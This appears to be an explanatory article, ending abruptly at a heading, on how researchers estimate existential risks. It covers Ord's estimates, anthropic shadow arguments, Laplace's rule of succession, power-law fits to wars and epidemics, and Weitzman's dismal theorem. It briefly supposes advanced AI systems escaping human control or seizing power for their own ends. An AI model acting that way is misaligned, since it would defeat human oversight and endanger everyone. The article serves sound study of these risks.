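# Existential risk from new technologies: estimating its probability and managing it under uncertainty

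## What is an existential risk, and what does its probability mean?

An existential risk is the possibility of an event that would cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's future potential. Researchers call such an event an existential catastrophe. They also use "existential risk" for the probability of such an event over a stated period, often the next hundred years. Some possible causes are natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Others come from human activity, including nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens (viruses or bacteria altered to be more dangerous) and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

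Research on existential risk has grown over the last two decades, and much of it tries to estimate the probability of these risks. Anyone who divides a budget between them needs some idea of how likely each one is. But no existential catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can count past cases. A figure such as "one in six this century" therefore means something different from the probability of a house fire, which can be estimated from past fires.

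### Existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006) as one that threatens to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or "permanently and drastically to curtail its potential". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". According to a forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Ord includes extinction and two outcomes that leave people alive: a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, and a dystopia that nobody can undo.

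These definitions rest partly on values. Bostrom's later wording refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes that the word is open to interpretation. Critics think Bostrom's picture of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, and they doubt that most people alive today share that picture. Values matter much more in judging dystopia than extinction, since two people could agree on every fact about a future society and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

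A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that need not be existential, and researchers set different minimum sizes for it. In a 2008 book they edited, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković put the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by the risk analyst Seth Baum (*Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2009). According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people.

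Whether the influenza pandemic of 1918 counts as a global catastrophe depends on the choice of threshold. It killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, and estimates of the toll run from 17.4 million to 100 million, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. It was not an existential catastrophe by anyone's definition, because populations and economies recovered. Covid-19 belongs in the same class. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, Ord puts its death toll at more than 25 million and says that it "was not an existential risk".

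Any example of an existential catastrophe has to be hypothetical. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" pandemic, in which a pathogen with a long incubation period spreads to most of humanity before anyone falls ill. If it then killed so many people that the survivors could never rebuild an advanced society, it would be an existential catastrophe. If their descendants did rebuild, even after several centuries, it would be only a global catastrophe. Whether a catastrophe is existential therefore depends on what happens afterwards, which is one reason the probability of an existential catastrophe is so hard to estimate.

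### Why there is no accident record

A motor insurer can price a policy because millions of similar people drive in similar cars and conditions every year, and a steady share of them crash. Aircraft crash far less often, but airlines operate so many flights that investigators still have many accidents to study. Estimating either risk this way requires many comparable trials and people who are still alive afterwards to record the results.

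We have no past cases from which to estimate the existential risk from engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Bostrom points out in a 2006 article that we know no existential disaster has ever occurred, since we are still here. His earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), contrasts these dangers with the personal, local and endurable hazards that people have long faced, and argues that ordinary risk management does not work on them. An aviation authority can improve its rules after each crash, but nobody would be left to do so after an extinction.

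Smaller accidents have happened. Laboratory workers have caught the pathogens they were studying, and software has failed in expensive ways. But an analyst who uses these events to estimate the probability of a worldwide catastrophe has to assume something about how small accidents relate to enormous ones. Past and future cases are also not comparable in the way they are for cars, since next year's cars will behave much like this year's. The most discussed AI scenario concerns systems with superhuman planning ability that escape human control, and the behaviour of weaker systems may be a poor guide to theirs.

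ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguishes three obstacles to a robust estimate, and more than one can apply to the same risk. Some events are extremely rare, so there is little evidence about them. Some developments are unprecedented, so researchers rely on expert judgement. And some scenarios involve several risks or trends that interact, as when a nuclear war leaves a society unable to respond to a pandemic. Asteroid impacts mainly present the first obstacle, while engineered pathogens and AI present the second and very possibly the third.

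### Frequency, credence and two kinds of uncertainty

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two notions of what it means to give such an event a probability. A frequentist probability reflects how often something happens over many repetitions. For example, a die lands on six about one time in six, which anyone can check by rolling it many times. A Bayesian probability is a credence, meaning a person's degree of confidence in a claim, which they revise from a prior credence by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Frequentist probabilities are more common in public health, while credences dominate the study of existential risk.

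The theorem is easiest to follow with odds. Suppose a person's prior credence in an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees a new safety result that she judges three times as likely if the catastrophe will not happen as if it will. Her odds fall to 1 to 27, which is a credence of 1 in 28. A colleague who started at 1 in 100 (odds of 1 to 99) and reads the evidence in the same way ends at 1 in 298. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still differ by about a factor of ten. Beard and colleagues note that in most sciences the prior hardly matters, because accumulating data eventually outweighs it. Where evidence is sparse, the prior has a disproportionate effect on the answer.

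Anyone who states a credence still owes others the reasons for it, and they can dispute those reasons. But they cannot check one estimate of the probability of human extinction against a series of outcomes, as they could check a weather forecaster's probabilities of rain. Some theorists conclude that a single probability is the wrong way to express such a belief.

A second distinction is between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Large volcanic eruptions involve both. Rougier and colleagues (2018), whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, suggest that an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Indonesian supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago, happens on average once every 60,000 to 6 million years. Even a geologist who knew the exact average interval could not say in which century the next one would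 come, and that uncertainty is aleatory. But geologists do not know the interval, so the chance in a given century could be anywhere from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 600. This uncertainty is epistemic, and better geology could narrow the range. With AI, most of the uncertainty is probably epistemic, because people do not know how future systems will work or how well anyone will control them.

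A probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of an uncertain quantity, can show this sort of gap in a way that a single number can't. Ord's example is climate sensitivity, which is roughly the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave it about a two-thirds chance of being between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Reporting only the midpoint, 3°C, would leave out the roughly 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4.5°C, and Ord thinks much of the existential risk from climate change came from values that high.

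The IPCC has since narrowed the range for climate sensitivity to between 2.5°C and 4°C and given a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. Ord lowered his estimate of the danger as a result. He calls this kind of change evidential, because researchers learned that the risk had always been lower than they feared. Cutting emissions changes the risk causally. An estimate can fall for either reason, but only a causal reduction is a policy success.

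### From a yearly chance to a chance over a century

Estimates come with different time spans, so readers need a way to convert them. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*. If the hazard rate stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the probability *P* that the event happens at some point in those years is whatever remains:

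*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

With a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.998^100, or about 82%, which leaves a risk of about 18%. Adding 0.2% a hundred times would give 20%, which is slightly too high because the event can end humanity's prospects only once. The same formula can convert a risk per century into a yearly rate. A risk of one in six per century means a five in six chance of survival, so the yearly rate is 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18%.

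A small yearly risk becomes a large one over a long enough period. At 0.18% a year, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. This assumes a constant rate, and there is no strong reason to expect one, since new technologies could raise the rate and good safeguards could lower it. If the rate varies, the overall chance of survival is found by multiplying together the chances of surviving each year.

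Long-term risk also depends on how uncertain we are about the yearly hazard, so two people can report the same yearly average and expect quite different long-term futures. An analyst might give equal credence to a yearly hazard of 0.02% and one of 0.38%, for an average of 0.2%. Over one century, the two possibilities imply risks of about 2% and 32%, which average 17%, close to the 18% from a constant 0.2%. Over ten centuries, they imply about 18% and 98%, which average 58%, whereas a constant 0.2% gives 86%.

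### Ord's estimates for the next hundred years

*The Precipice* gives an unusually complete set of probability estimates for existential risks. Ord reprinted them in a policy paper for the British government, *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk Management* (Ord, 2021). They are his own credences, formed after long study of the evidence.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Chance within the next 100 years |
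|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
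| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **about 1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **about 1 in 6** |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by human activity, and "unaligned" AI is AI whose goals do not match those of people. Ord counts ordinary pandemics as anthropogenic because travel and farming affect how diseases arise and spread. If the anthropogenic risks were independent, their combined probability would be about 18%, which is close to one in six given how heavily he rounds. AI accounts for more than half of the total, while nuclear war and climate change add very little.

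The figures also depend on an assumption about how people behave. Ord assumes that humanity will recognise the danger and take significant steps to reduce it, and he thinks the risk would be about twice as high otherwise. Beard and colleagues generally interpret the estimates they review as assuming that people will keep reducing risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made, so comparing Ord's total with those estimates would be misleading.

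Ord warns readers not to take the numbers as completely objective or precise. They are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, which he puts at 1 in 10, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by someone who worked on the subject with the research group Convergence Analysis, finds even this surprisingly confident and suggests that uncertainty about the order of magnitude itself might still be appropriate after years of research. The post also questions what Ord's largest entry, "unaligned AI", covers. It could include a system that seizes power for its own ends, one that makes a disastrous mistake while trying to obey, or one that faithfully serves a malicious owner. If Ord's estimate covers only the first case, his total for AI ought to be higher.

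The warnings tend to be left out when the number is repeated. The summary of Ord's own policy paper for officials states that "there is roughly a one in six chance" of existential catastrophe, and the main text says that he "calculate[s]" it. A civil servant who read only those pages could think the figure came from a model, though the table in the annex is labelled "rough estimates".

Several critics think Ord's main estimates are too high. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that neither engineered pandemics nor unaligned AI poses nearly as much risk as he contends. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that David Thorstad raises similar objections to the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics, and considers it reasonable to see "some element of guesswork" in the total. ÓhÉigeartaigh also notes that a 2008 survey of experts produced a similar total. That agreement gives Ord's figure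 limited support, since the experts also relied on subjective judgement.

### How good are the methods?

Ord's table is part of a larger literature. Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and assessed the methods behind them on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is whether it gives an honest measure of doubt and helps to correct bias. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it, and utility is how far the results help people to choose policies and explain them to others. They call the assessment informal, and the ratings, which run from Very Low to High, are their own judgements.

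| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as reasoning from humanity's place in history | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which trace the combinations of failures behind a disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also represent how those failures depend on each other | Medium to High | High | Low | Medium |
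| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Averaging many people's judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The remaining methods combine expert opinions in more structured ways, and the review favors using them more. It finds no single best method. Its stronger criticism is that researchers in the field often repeat weak estimates when sounder ones exist. For example, one widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic.

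They also found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. This was true of every source on AI, the hazard that contributes most to Ord's total.

Baum replied to the review in 2020, and his employer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), published a summary of his argument. He argues that the methods rated as giving better results are also rated as harder to use, and the table fits this pattern fairly well. More basically, he argues that the probability of an existential catastrophe has no definite meaning until somebody sets a minimum severity. Beard and colleagues set theirs at the collapse of civilisation, while other studies use human extinction. Whatever the threshold, an analyst has to multiply the probability of the initial event by the probability that its harm will pass that threshold.

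The probability of a "nuclear catastrophe" depends on how bad a war must be to count as one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 20%, and that such a war would have a 60% chance of killing at least 10 million people, a 20% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, and a 1% chance of leaving civilisation unable ever to recover. The probability of catastrophe this century is then 12%, 4% or 0.2%, depending on which of these outcomes defines it. The last is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how much destruction would make recovery impossible.

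Some apparent disagreements may come from differing definitions. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's view that full human extinction from an engineered pathogen is extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Unlike their judgment, Ord's figure includes collapse without recovery. The gap looks too wide for definitions to explain all of it, but nobody can tell how much is a real dispute about biology until both sides estimate the same outcome.

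Baum adds that estimating the probability is not always worth the effort. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, a government should adopt it whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The size of the risk matters only when the measure costs money or requires giving up something else of value.

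## What can the past tell us about a catastrophe that has never happened?

Humanity's own survival is the longest record for estimating existential risk. *Homo sapiens* has lived through at least 200,000 years of asteroid impacts, eruptions and disease, which would be very unlikely if natural causes had a good chance of wiping out the species in any given millennium. Shorter records cover wars and epidemics that killed millions of people, and the decades in which nuclear-armed rivals have avoided a nuclear war. Researchers have used all of these records to estimate the chance of a much worse catastrophe, but their results depend heavily on how they assume the records relate to it.

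### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the age of the species to limit how high the natural extinction risk can be. They assume a constant yearly risk, μ. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

*P*(survive *t* years) = e^(−μ*t*)

where e is about 2.718. For small yearly risks this gives almost the same answer as multiplying 1 − *h* by itself once for each year.

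If μ, the annual risk of natural extinction, were 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^−200, which is effectively zero, so the natural risk cannot plausibly be that high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find upper limits on μ by choosing a likelihood, which is the probability of surviving this long for a given μ, and solving for μ. Setting e^(−200,000μ) equal to one in a million gives μ = 13.8/200,000, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. Setting it equal to one in ten gives μ = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. They are nearly certain that the natural risk is below the first limit and modestly confident that it is below the second. A starting date earlier than 200,000 years ago would give tighter limits.

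| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives survival a likelihood of 1 in 10 | Yearly risk that gives survival a likelihood of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils from Morocco, which may have more primitive features | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

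A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord's estimate of the total natural risk is slightly lower, at 1 in 10,000 per century.

The probability that the risk is so high depends on the prior as well as the likelihood, so a likelihood of one in a million does not by itself make that probability one in a million. A person who began with equal credence in a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 and in a negligible one should now favour the negligible one by about a million to one. Someone who began a million to one in favour of the higher risk would now be evenly split. Hardly anyone has a prior that extreme, so most people should now reject the higher risk.

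The limit of 1 in 87,000 a year also agrees with other evidence. Fossil studies put the typical extinction rate for mammals at no more than about 1.8 per million species-years, or 1 in 560,000 a year, and a typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. One estimate is that eruptions ejecting more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years. That rate would exceed the limit if each eruption killed everyone, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after the eruption of Toba, the most severe of the past two million years.

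### The anthropic shadow

Perhaps long survival is weak evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. People can only find themselves in a world where no catastrophe wiped out their ancestors, however dangerous that world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record therefore leads people to underestimate any hazard that could have prevented their existence. The "anthropic shadow" is their name for the catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past. ("Anthropic" here means connected with the existence of observers, and has nothing to do with "anthropogenic".)

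Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a hundred such worlds, fifty have no eruption, and five have an eruption that people survive. Observers therefore exist in 55 worlds, and only 1 in 11 of those has an eruption in its past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues think people should have no confidence at all in an estimate based on history for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

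They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares. The bias matters less where researchers have evidence from outside Earth's own past. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit today, and the count doesn't depend on whether one of them hit us.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limit against this objection. They modelled how long a human species needs before it can study its own past, since only a species with something like science could notice how long it had survived. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction never changes their limits by more than about a factor of two. If the extinction risk were very high, the few populations that developed science would have done so early and would look back on a short history, so a long history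 is still evidence of a low risk.

The correction is large only if science could hardly have developed before nearly 200,000 years had passed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The timing therefore seems to have depended a good deal on chance.

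In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) goes further and argues that the original limits needed no correction. He says that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth with supervolcanoes, and Jill, who lives on a Mars where nobody faces extinction. Both know Earth's complete eruption history, but only Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. Since they now know the same facts about Earth, and Jack learns nothing more about volcanoes from knowing that he is Jack, he can take the record at face value if Jill can.

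Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it leaves out part of the evidence. If the chance of surviving each eruption is still 10%, people are about 281 times as likely to get through eleven periods when the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period as when it is 1 in 2. Given that they got through, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Combining the two ratios, surviving all eleven periods with exactly one eruption is 281/3.9, or about 72, times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over 1 in 2 by the same ratio.

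Thomas finds a similar omission in the test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They take it as given that humans lasted long enough to do science, and then ask what the age of the species adds. But lasting that long is evidence of a low risk, and when Thomas includes it, he gets the uncorrected limits back. He also reworks an estimate by Max Tegmark and Bostrom of how often a physical event such as vacuum decay would destroy our part of the universe, raising the lower limit on the average interval from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion.

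Thomas's reply assumes that we should match our credence to a known chance even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. Philosophers still dispute this assumption, but his case seems persuasive, because otherwise Jack and Jill would disagree about volcanoes while agreeing on every fact about them. For human extinction from natural causes, though, the dispute matters little unless science really did need a fixed and very long delay.

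### Why the limit does not cover new technologies

The survival limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. That is a reasonable assumption for asteroids. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI did not exist for almost all of the 200,000 years, so our survival through those years is no evidence that they are safe.

The same formula shows that a short record can rule out very little. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, so *t* = 81, and a likelihood of one in ten corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of 2.3/81, or about 2.8%. Over a century, that would amount to a 94% chance. Very few people believe the risk is nearly that high, but they need reasons other than the length of the record. For a technology that nobody has built yet, *t* is zero, and every level of risk has the same likelihood.

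Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the new risks are much higher than the natural ones. They note that President Kennedy put the chance of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the 1 in 1,000 is assumed for the sake of argument and Kennedy's odds were one man's judgement.

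Some hazards are partly natural and partly modern. A disease that arises in animals may spread much further by air travel than it could have among scattered bands of hunters. The survival record is still useful for assessing such hazards. Anyone who claims that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times.

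### Predicting from a run of quiet years

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession to predict an event from a series of trials. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives it a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. Unlike the past frequency, *s*/*n*, this is never zero, which makes the rule tempting to use for events that have never happened.

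The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since then no two nuclear-armed states have fought each other with nuclear weapons. With *s* = 0 wars in *n* = 77 years, the chance of such a war next year is 1/79, or about 1.3%.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem and a prior that gives equal weight to every yearly chance *p* between 0 and 1. For a known *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which averages to 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. The averaged chance is therefore 1/78 for 77 quiet years and 1/79 for 78. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that another quiet year will follow the first 77, which is 78/79.

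The same steps give a 56% chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years. The averaged chance of 177 quiet years is 1/178. Dividing by 1/78 gives a 78/178 chance that the next hundred years will be quiet, which leaves a 100/178 chance of at least one war.

Treating 1/79 as a known and constant hazard rate gives a higher figure, 1 − (78/79)^100, or 72%. The figures differ because Laplace's rule, unlike the constant-rate calculation, treats every quiet year as further evidence that the yearly chance is low. Its estimate falls from 1/79 to 1/80 after one more quiet year, and to 1/178 for the last year of the century if every year before it is quiet.

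Both figures depend on the prior, and Laplace's prior is a strange one here. It implies that in 1949, before any quiet years, people should have put the probability of nuclear war in the following year at 1 in 2. Someone who thought that deterrence made war unlikely from the start could represent this by adding imaginary quiet years to the record. With 98 of them, the probability for the first year would have been 1 in 100. After 77 real quiet years, it would be 1 in 177 for next year and 36% for the next century. If the first-year probability had been 1 in 1,000, the figures would now be 1 in 1,077 and 8.5%. Across these three priors, the same 77 quiet years give a probability for the next century of between 8.5% and 56%.

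The rule also counts 1962 as an ordinary quiet year, although the world seems to have come close to war. And we can't use years of peace to estimate how likely it is that a nuclear war would prevent recovery.

The rule breaks down when applied to a technology in its first year. With *n* = 0, it gives any harm a 1/2 chance of happening in the next year and a 100/101 chance over the next century, and it gives these same chances to harms that rule each other out.

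### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Wars and epidemics have killed people on very different scales, and analysts can use the smaller ones to estimate the chance of a much larger one. They usually do this with a power law:

*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*x*/*x*_min)^−α

*X* is the number of deaths in an event, *x*_min is the smallest size at which the law applies, and α (alpha) sets how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. If α is 1, an event is half as likely to exceed 2 million deaths as it is to exceed 1 million, and a quarter as likely to exceed 4 million. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average.

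Small differences in α greatly change the probabilities far out in the tail. Suppose the law holds from 1 million deaths up to 8 billion, roughly everyone alive.

| α | Chance that an event killing at least 1 million kills at least 2 million | Chance that it kills at least 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | about 1% |
| 1 | 50% | about 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 35% | about 0.0001% |

The middle column varies by a factor of two and the last column by a factor of 8,000. An analyst with a few dozen past events may struggle to tell the first exponent from the second, which leaves the answer uncertain by a factor of about ninety.

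Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested a power law on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to 16.6 million (the Second World War). The law fit the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well, with α at about 0.53. (He reports 1.53 because he uses the version of the law for the probability of an exact size.) He also found that new wars began at random at a steady average rate, about one every 1.91 years.

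Clauset illustrates such a distribution by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. Most people would be very short, 180 million of them only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass thousands of short ones and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

He thinks the peace between great powers since 1945 could mislead people in this way. There were 19 large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) from 1823 to 1939, and only five from 1940 to 2003. But in simulations where the underlying risk never changes, a period at least that peaceful appears 62% of the time. The pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before we could statistically distinguish it from luck. If the underlying risk hasn't changed, the chance of a war at least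 as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, likewise concludes that the likelihood of a large war has not changed over 200 years. He acknowledges that his result cannot rule out a modest decline, and notes separate evidence for mechanisms that make war less likely.

The method can also forecast wars larger than any in the record. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports his estimate of the time until a war with a billion battle deaths. The median is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than 400 years and a 95% chance of less than 11,000. Such a war would have sixty times as many battle deaths as the worst war in the data, and no observation shows that the power law still holds for wars that large.

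Even if the power law holds, the uncertainty is large. The standard error on Clauset's exponent, α, is 0.07. The chance that a war with a million deaths reaches 8 billion is 1.6% if α is one standard error below the estimate, at 0.46, and about 0.5% if it is one standard error above, at 0.60. Battle deaths also exclude most of the civilians that an existential catastrophe would kill.

### A death toll cannot exceed the population

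In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) used a longer record that counts both soldiers and civilians. It covers 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Their fit corresponds to an α of about 0.67, which means that a conflict that kills at least a million people has about a 1 in 400 chance of killing 8 billion.

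When α is 1 or less, the average of a power law is infinite. The size of the largest events outweighs their rarity, so the average of a sample keeps jumping upwards as more data arrive. The average number of deaths in a war can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. A pure power law must therefore be wrong somewhere below the world population, even if it fits every war in the record.

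Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. They replace each death toll *y* with

*z* = *L* − *H* log((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*))

where *L* is the smallest toll they consider, *H* is the world population, which they put at 7.2 billion, and log is the natural logarithm. For the tolls that history has produced, this changes almost nothing, and 73 million deaths becomes about 73.4 million. But half the population becomes about 5 billion, 99% becomes about 33 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution on the stretched scale, where there is no upper limit, and then convert the results back to real deaths.

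The average is now finite, and it is higher than the average of past wars. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, after adjusting old death tolls to today's population, the average toll in the record is 17.7 million, while the fitted distribution has an average of 36.9 million. The second figure is called the "shadow mean" because the largest wars that contribute to it have not happened yet. The shadow mean is a different idea from the anthropic shadow and applies to any sample too short to contain the rarest events.

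Much of the data is poor. Historians attribute 13 million deaths to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, but the true figure could be a tenth of that, and some "wars" in the record, such as the Mongol invasions, are labels for many separate conflicts. Cirillo and Taleb repeated their fit with different estimates and with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed at random. In more than 99% of these trials, the tail was still heavy enough to imply an infinite average without the cap. Like Clauset, they see no clear decline in war. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have come 93 years apart on average, at very irregular intervals, so sixty years without one is little evidence of a decline.

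The part of the curve nearest the cap is a bigger problem for an estimate of extinction than the quality of the data. No conflict in the record killed more than 19% of the people then alive. The method assumes that the same tail continues from there nearly to the whole population, and there are reasons to doubt this. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Killing the last million people on remote islands might be much harder than killing the previous million in cities. If so, the probability falls faster near the end than the fitted curve does. In a war fought with a contagious weapon, it might fall more slowly than the curve.

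Epidemics also appear to have heavy tails. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the same stretching method to outbreaks over the past 2,500 years and again found a tail so heavy that an average of past death tolls would be a poor guide. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marco Marani and co-authors, 2021) compiled a record of epidemics since 1600, measured each by its deaths per year as a share of the world population, and found a power-law tail with an exponent of about 0.71.

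Marani and co-authors also allowed the rate of new epidemics to change over time, whereas Clauset holds the rate of wars constant. The rate of epidemics changed a great deal, and they estimate that the yearly chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza has varied between about 0.3% and 1.9% since 1600. Under current conditions, they estimate that one would occur about every 400 years, but they expect the risk to rise as people come into closer contact with animal diseases. Their record consists of natural epidemics, so their estimates don't cover a pathogen designed to be worse.

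### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A heavy tail causes even more trouble when analysts weigh losses by how much they matter. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain conditions, people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. He called this result the dismal theorem.

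For the expected value of an extra dollar to be infinite, its value must rise without limit as people grow poorer, and the probability of extreme poverty must fall too slowly to compensate. Suppose that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time a society's income halves, and that the chance of *n* halvings is proportional to 1/*n*³. The expected value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the sum of 4^*n*/*n*³ over all *n*. The term is 4 for one halving, about 8 for five, about 1,000 for ten and about 137 million for twenty. The terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite. If each further halving were instead ten times less likely than the one before, the terms would shrink and the sum would be small.

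Weitzman argued that climate change could meet these conditions because people have too little data to know how variable the future is. Even if warming follows a thin-tailed distribution, uncertainty about the spread of that distribution gives the forecast a heavy tail. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that he put the probability of 20 degrees of warming at roughly 1%. The IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity makes such extreme warming less likely, but the theorem applies to any hazard with little data.

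William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only in special circumstances. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising once income falls below some very low level, or if the tail is a little thinner, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works. He also objected that people who accepted the theorem would pay any price to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin, and societies do not act that way towards asteroids and other remote dangers.

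Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, and Weitzman himself had proposed a cap based on the finite value that people place on their lives. But a finite answer can still be useless for setting a budget. In the example above, an analyst who stops the sum at ten halvings, because no society could be poorer than that, gets about 1,600, while one who stops at twenty gets about 190 million. No past disaster shows where to stop, so the result depends on which cap the analyst chooses. Any cost-benefit analysis of existential risk faces this problem, even if nobody accepts the theorem.

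### When the technology itself is changing

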